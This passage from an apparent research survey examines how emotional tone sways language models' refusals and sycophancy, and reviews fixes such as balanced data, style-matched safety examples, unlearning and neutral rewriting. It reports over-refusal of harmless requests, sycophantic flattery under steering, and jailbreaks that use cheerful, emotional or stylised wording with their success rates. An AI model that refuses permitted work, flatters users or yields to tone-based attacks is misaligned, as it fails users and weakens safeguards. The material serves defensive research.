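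On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance that the model picks an activity from 50% to about 77%, and a loss of 303 points lowers it from 50% to about 15%. These changes are large but far smaller than the 791-point gap between formatting data and defrauding the elderly, so an added emotion could decide a close choice without making the model prefer fraud. Choosing between two activities is also a different task from refusing a request, so the experiment is indirect evidence about refusal.

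Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is more closely related to tone. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a profound gift.

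Warmth inside the model can thus weaken its resistance to a user's claims, even when the message is unchanged. But these results don't fit a simple rule about arousal. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, raising arousal made Llama agree more often with the user's stated opinions, whereas in Claude, adding calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. Llama answered multiple-choice questions while Claude wrote full replies, and this difference may matter as much as the difference between the models. The multiple-choice results are also hard to explain by lexical mediation, because a one-letter answer needs no opening word of agreement.

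The arrangement of emotions within a model is not enough to predict its behaviour. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that the distances between 21 emotions were very similar in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a correlation of 0.813, but that the two models had nearly opposite profiles on a test of compliance. The difference in compliance must come from how the rest of each model uses these representations.

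### How tone can sway a signal that follows content

A model can represent the danger in a request correctly and still be swayed by emotion, because content and tone may feed into the same signal. Suppose that a fear signal f is the sum of a contribution from danger and one from tone:

f = danger + tone

In this invented example, the model responds cautiously if the signal f, the sum of a dose term and a tone term, is above 2. A dangerous dose adds 3 and a safe one adds 0. A cheerful tone subtracts 1.5 and a neutral tone adds 0. With the dangerous dose, f is 3 in a neutral message and 1.5 in a cheerful one, so the model is cautious only when the message is neutral. In both tones, f is 3 points higher for the dangerous dose than for the safe one, so a researcher who varied only the dose would find that f followed the danger perfectly. Steering adds a third term to the sum.

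The Tylenol experiment compared a safe and a dangerous dose in a cheerful message but didn't include a neutral version, so it can't show whether cheerfulness weakened the response to danger. Miao and colleagues varied the emotion but not the danger within each request. Testing each dose in each tone would show the effects of both dose and tone, and the later layers would be the place to look for them.

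It would also matter whose emotion the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. The vectors measured just before the reply predicted its tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those measured at the end of the user's message (0.59), so by the time Claude begins to write, the vectors mostly reflect the reply it is about to give. A cheerful user could make refusal less likely by making the request seem safer, or by making a cheerful reply more likely, since refusals seldom sound cheerful.

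Training changes this emotional starting point. Just before its replies, the finished Claude had more active "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors than the base model and less active "playful" and "enthusiastic" ones. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. In Llama, steering towards low arousal raised refusal, so a more subdued model might also be more cautious. But Anthropic's training also changed many other things, including the model's preferences about unsafe tasks, so the comparison can't show that the gloomier tone made Claude refuse more.

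## Changes to data and inputs that weaken the link

In the skewed training set of 1,000 requests, 450 of the 500 harmful requests sounded grim and 450 of the 500 harmless ones sounded pleasant. If the developer rebalances the set so that each of the four combinations of tone and label has 250 requests, half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones sound pleasant, so the likelihood ratio of pleasant wording is 0.5/0.5, or 1. A request whose content gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is harmful then has an 80% probability of being harmful, whatever its tone. With the skewed set, that probability was 31% for pleasant wording and 97% for grim wording.

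A rule that refused every grim request and answered every pleasant one would now be right on 500 of the 1,000 requests, which is no better than guessing, so training would no longer reinforce it.

### Three ways to balance tone

One way to balance the set is to write a second version of every request in the opposite tone and give it the same label. Adding pleasant versions of the 450 grim harmful requests and grim versions of the 50 pleasant ones gives 500 harmful requests in each tone. The same method balances the harmless requests.

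The developer could instead keep the tone and change the content, for example by turning a grim request for help with a crime into an equally grim question about a failed harvest. This also gives 500 requests for each combination of tone and content. Pairs that differ only in tone teach the model that tone doesn't change the right response, and these pairs teach it that content does.

Reweighting needs no new text. If each request in the two rare combinations has a weight of 5 and each request in the two common ones has a weight of 5/9, every combination has a total weight of 250. But 100 requests then carry half the total weight. The reweighted set holds about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted requests, according to a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each request. A model might also memorise the 100 rare requests and learn nothing general from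 them.

Reweighting balances tone only over the whole set, not within each topic as pairs do. If all 50 grim harmless requests are about gardens, giving them extra weight won't add one about medicine.

Changing the weight of a whole label, as α does in the formula for safety training, doesn't weaken the link either. Whatever the weight, 10% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones still sound pleasant, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 to 9.

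### Pairs that change the content

Training on such pairs goes back to work on simpler text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones became negative. The editors had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. The original and edited reviews of a horror film therefore shared a genre but gave opposite verdicts, so genre no longer helped to predict whether a review was favourable.

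The table shows how often one neural network classified reviews correctly after training on each version.

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The classifier trained on the original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones. Training on both sets removed most of this weakness without lowering accuracy on the originals. BERT, a pretrained language model, was less affected by the edits to film reviews, but it lost more than 30 percentage points on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

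That second task also allowed a direct test of the shortcut. A classifier that saw only one of the two sentences correctly labeled about 69% of the original examples, which it could do only by using spurious cues. When trained on the combined data, the same kind of classifier did hardly better than guessing.

In the film reviews, sentiment was the correct answer and genre was the spurious cue. For refusal, sentiment may be the spurious cue, so the editor would have to change the request and keep its emotional tone the same.

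Recent safety datasets use similar pairs, but hold the topic or vocabulary constant rather than the tone. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both requests in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals on new borderline requests, while the model still refused most of the requests it was meant to. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement.

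The harmless request in each pair also must not be too obviously harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs, generated with Claude Opus 4.6, in which the harmful and harmless requests share sensitive keywords. The harmless ones leave out stated protective purposes, such as preventing the harm, because models recognise those requests as safe and almost never refuse them. If every harmless example stated such a purpose, a model could learn to treat reassurance as a sign of harmlessness, even though anyone can add it to a request.

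*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses unpaired collections for a similar goal. It trains models to distinguish 250 harmless XSTest questions that look toxic from 500 toxic prompts taken from a separate conversation dataset. Because different people wrote the two collections, any difference in tone between them could become a new cue.

Xue and colleagues found that models learn to refuse the harmless remnants of harmful requests. They then used 248 of these remnants as harmless training examples in place of about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the results for their Llama-3 model.

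| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus remnants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, three benchmarks | 80–86% | 0–1% | 2–8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard questions refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |

The remnants prevented nearly all refusals of mathematics problems and many other false refusals, but slightly reduced safety. The model still refused far more harmless requests than before fine-tuning. Safety fell more in a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning. Attack success on one benchmark was 25% with the remnants and 8% with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues measured usefulness by counting refusals of mathematics and database problems, not by checking whether the answers were correct.

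The similarity between harmful and harmless examples seems to matter more than their number. When Xue and colleagues replaced the remnants with looser paraphrases, refusals of ordinary requests from a general dialogue collection rose from 21% to 60%, while attack success fell from 8% to 4%. The remnants often keep the harmful request's polite opening, so they may also make the tone of the two sets more alike, though Xue and colleagues didn't measure this.

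### Refusals in the same style as the fine-tuning data

A developer who balances the safety data can still bring the shortcut back by fine-tuning the model. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless requests in one style made models more willing to answer harmful requests in that style. Their fix, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests written in the style of the fine-tuning data, each paired with a refusal. If a company fine-tunes a model on requests for legal documents, the 50 harmful requests would also ask for legal documents.

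For real datasets, which contain many styles, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the style phrases. They then sampled ten common word pairs from those phrases and had GPT-4o work one or more into each safety example.

So few examples may be enough because the likelihood ratio depends on the share of requests within each label that ask for lists, not on the number of refusals. If all 10,000 harmless requests in a dataset ask for lists and all 50 harmful ones do too, the list format has a likelihood ratio of 1. If only 5 of the 50 harmful requests ask for lists, the ratio is 0.1, and the format becomes strong evidence that a request is harmless. The models had also been through safety training already, so the new examples only had to preserve an existing tendency to refuse.

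Xiao and colleagues chose the number 50 by experiment. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on list requests, adding more safety examples lowered attack success further, but the model's lists improved less.

They then tested three models on six styles. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests written in the training style.

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in assorted styles | Safety examples in the same style |
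|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Across all three models (the others were Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 12B), matched examples brought attack success below its starting level in all 18 combinations of model and style. With assorted examples, attack success rose in 12 of the 18. On two real instruction datasets with mixed styles, matching also gave the lowest attack success, but it was only 0.6 to 5.8 points lower than with assorted examples.

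Xiao and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing the models' answers to harmless requests with GPT-4o's. In most cases, models trained with SafeStyle kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. An exception was Qwen in Shakespearean English, whose win rate rose by 6.5 points with SafeStyle, compared with 12.2 points without any safety examples. The study did not measure false refusals. If the models had refused many ordinary requests, their win rates would have fallen, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous could have gone unnoticed.

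The evidence on unseen styles is weaker than it first appears because the averages include the training style. After Llama had trained on news stories or legal documents with SafeStyle, its average attack success over six styles fell by about 1.5 points. If the training style's results were the same as in the main experiment, attack success in the other five fell by an average of 0.3 points or less. By the same calculation, the assorted safety examples lowered it by 2 to 3 points, perhaps because they covered more styles. Matching therefore seems to protect mainly against attacks in the matched style, and a more varied set of safety examples seems to protect more broadly.

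The equivalent for emotional tone would be to make the harmful requests in the safety data as cheerful, on average, as the harmless requests in the fine-tuning data. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, but their method would need little change.

### Teaching a different response

Developers can also change the responses the model learns to give. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that removing the stock refusal sentence from safety examples, while keeping the explanation of what was wrong, reduced false refusals. Mistral-7B went from answering 49% of harmless XSTest questions to answering 75%, and Llama improved by a similar amount.

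Mistral's compliance with plainly harmful requests rose slightly, from 1% to 4% on one benchmark and from 0% to 6% on another. On four harder collections that include disguised requests, average compliance was 15% without the stock sentence and 16% with it. General ability hardly changed. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama averaged 53.3% without the sentence and 54.1% with it, while Mistral averaged 47.7% and 47.1%.

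The researchers also tested what made the stock sentence harmful. Moving it to the end of the response raised the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Replacing it with 15 different refusals, some of them empathetic, raised the share to 55%. But when every explanation began with a friendly "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama answered only 44%, compared with 71% for explanations alone. The friendly opening did almost as much damage as the apologetic refusal, which suggests that repetition matters more than tone.

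The most direct test used five words with bad connotations, including "kill" and "shoot". The researchers added stock refusals only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for harmless questions about drugs stayed at 80%. The effect was less specific for "money", because the share of those questions answered fell by at least 18 points with all five versions of the training data.

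This design would also work for emotional tone. A researcher could attach stock refusals only to the harmful requests in a training set that sound grim, then test whether the model refuses grim-sounding harmless requests more often.

In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to harmful requests with harmless jokes instead of refusals. For 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, their dataset had a joke as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. For 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it had a normal answer as the preferred response and a joke as the rejected one.

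On 100 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 2%, while its share of safe responses rose from 97% to 100%. When an attacker supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the share of safe responses rose from 41% to 100% in Llama and from 1% to 98% in an early Mistral model. A model can therefore avoid giving harmful help without using the words that usually begin a refusal.

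Cheerful requests may succeed partly because they make a cheerful reply more likely, a possibility the steering results left open. If so, safe responses that are also cheerful could stop requests from succeeding in this way. Wu and colleagues did not test this with requests in different tones. Llama's safety fell to between 77% and 92% when attackers disguised requests in unfamiliar formats, so separating safety from refusal phrases didn't make the model recognise every harmful request.

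The training had little effect on false refusals or general knowledge. Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest questions fell from 95.2% to 94.8%, and Mistral's from 97.2% to 94.0%. Two other methods, which strengthen refusals beyond the first words of a reply, left Llama complying with only 72% and 60% of these questions. On a sample of 500 general-knowledge questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.8% and Mistral's from 49.8% to 50.2%. The XSTest result is reassuring only if the judge counted replies that joked instead of answering as failures.

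The safety figures may make the model look somewhat safer than it is, since half of the 100 harmful test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the training requests and contains many near-copies. Jokes also have a drawback, because a person in despair who asks about a dangerous dose needs a serious response.

### Unlearning harmful knowledge

Unlearning tries to make a model unable to produce harmful answers instead of training it to refuse. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning had tied refusal to the first word of a question. They then tested two versions of unlearning in models that take images and text.

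The more effective version scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. It minimises

L = average over harmful x of ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the list of activations for harmful text x at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. A second part of the objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless questions close to normal. The other version of unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful material compared with the original model.

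The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard. Each reworded question began with the word typical of the opposite label, and there were three attempts at each harmful question.

| Training | Harmful answered: original | Harmful answered: reworded | Harmless refused: original | Harmless refused: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
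| Unlearning by lowering probability | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning by scrambling | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning greatly weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it. The developer still sorts the questions into those to unlearn and those to keep, although Chen and colleagues call the method label-free because it needs no refusals. If the first word or the tone differs between the two groups, the model can learn to scramble inputs based on that difference. This may be why rewording still made the model refuse more harmless questions.

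Scrambling reduced ordinary usefulness only slightly, lowering accuracy on four tests of questions about images by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On a second safety dataset, not used in training, the model with scrambling answered 18% of the harmful questions in their original wording, compared with 14% after supervised fine-tuning. It refused 18% of the harmless questions, compared with 69% after supervised fine-tuning.

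After scrambling, the attack success rate was low mainly because 94% of the model's responses to VLGuard's harmful questions were irrelevant. Only 5% were refusals. A user who asked something dangerous would usually get an unrelated reply, with no warning or suggestion of where to find help. Lowering the probability of harmful material produced 46% irrelevant replies and 51% refusals.

### Rewriting requests in a neutral tone

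Developers who can't retrain a model can change its input. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each emotional request in a neutral style before passing it to the model under test. The rewriting was meant to remove stylistic cues without changing the meaning.

The table shows average attack success across the paper's 16 models, calculated from its results. The emotional wording column covers the full rewrites in eleven tones.

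| Collection | Original wording | Emotional wording | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On HarmBench and MultiJail, neutral rewriting removed most of the increase in harmful answers that emotional wording had caused, but it did not make the models safer than they were with the original requests. On HarmBench, 11 of the 16 models gave harmful answers slightly more often after neutral rewriting than with the original wording. Llama-3.1-8B's rate, for example, was 2.5% with the original wording, 19.5% with emotional wording and 5.5% after neutral rewriting.

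On JailbreakHub, by contrast, the same model gave harmful answers to 49.4% of the requests in their original wording and 60.9% in emotional wording, but only 7.0% after neutral rewriting. If rewriting had removed only the added emotion, the rate should have returned to about 49%. JailbreakHub contains prompts that real users wrote to get past safety training, so GPT-4.1 probably removed some of their manipulative framing along with the tone. It may also have softened or left out harmful details.

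Panda and Rai argue that a drop after neutral rewriting is causal evidence for the effect of style. The JailbreakHub results undermine this argument because they suggest that the rewriting changed much more than style. A useful control would be to rewrite the emotional requests just as thoroughly but keep their tone. Human annotators could also check whether the neutral versions still ask for the same thing.

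A developer might welcome rewriting that removes manipulative framing as well as tone. But Panda and Rai did not measure false refusals or the usefulness of answers to harmless requests, and they did not test the method against attackers who adapt to it. A neutral version of the gardener's message might prevent a false refusal or lose a detail needed to identify the disease. The method also requires a second model to process every message.

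### Keeping emotional information that matters

Removing tone from the input causes particular problems when the tone is part of the task. If a user asks for help making an angry letter more polite, rewriting the input in a neutral tone may leave nothing to correct. If a user asks how to comfort a friend and is plainly grieving too, the model could give a competent answer that overlooks the user's grief.

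Neutral rewriting can also remove evidence that should affect safety, such as a sincere threat or signs of despair. The model would then have to respond as if neither were there. It could score very well on attack success while its responses to vulnerable users became worse, because the usual collections of harmful requests contain few examples that would reveal this.

A developer could keep both versions of the message, using the neutral one to check for harm and the original to write the reply. The check would still miss threats unless it also covered the original. If the model refused whenever either version failed the check, it would catch those threats and harmful requests hidden by cheerful wording, but it would still wrongly refuse harmless requests with grim wording. None of the studies described here tested such an arrangement.

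Balanced training data allows finer distinctions. The developer can pair cheerful, grim and neutral versions of the tomato question and train the model to answer all of them, though the answers may differ in warmth. The developer can leave threats and signs of despair out of those pairs, or give them their own examples with suitable responses. The label for whether to help should stay the same across tones unless the tone reveals a real danger.
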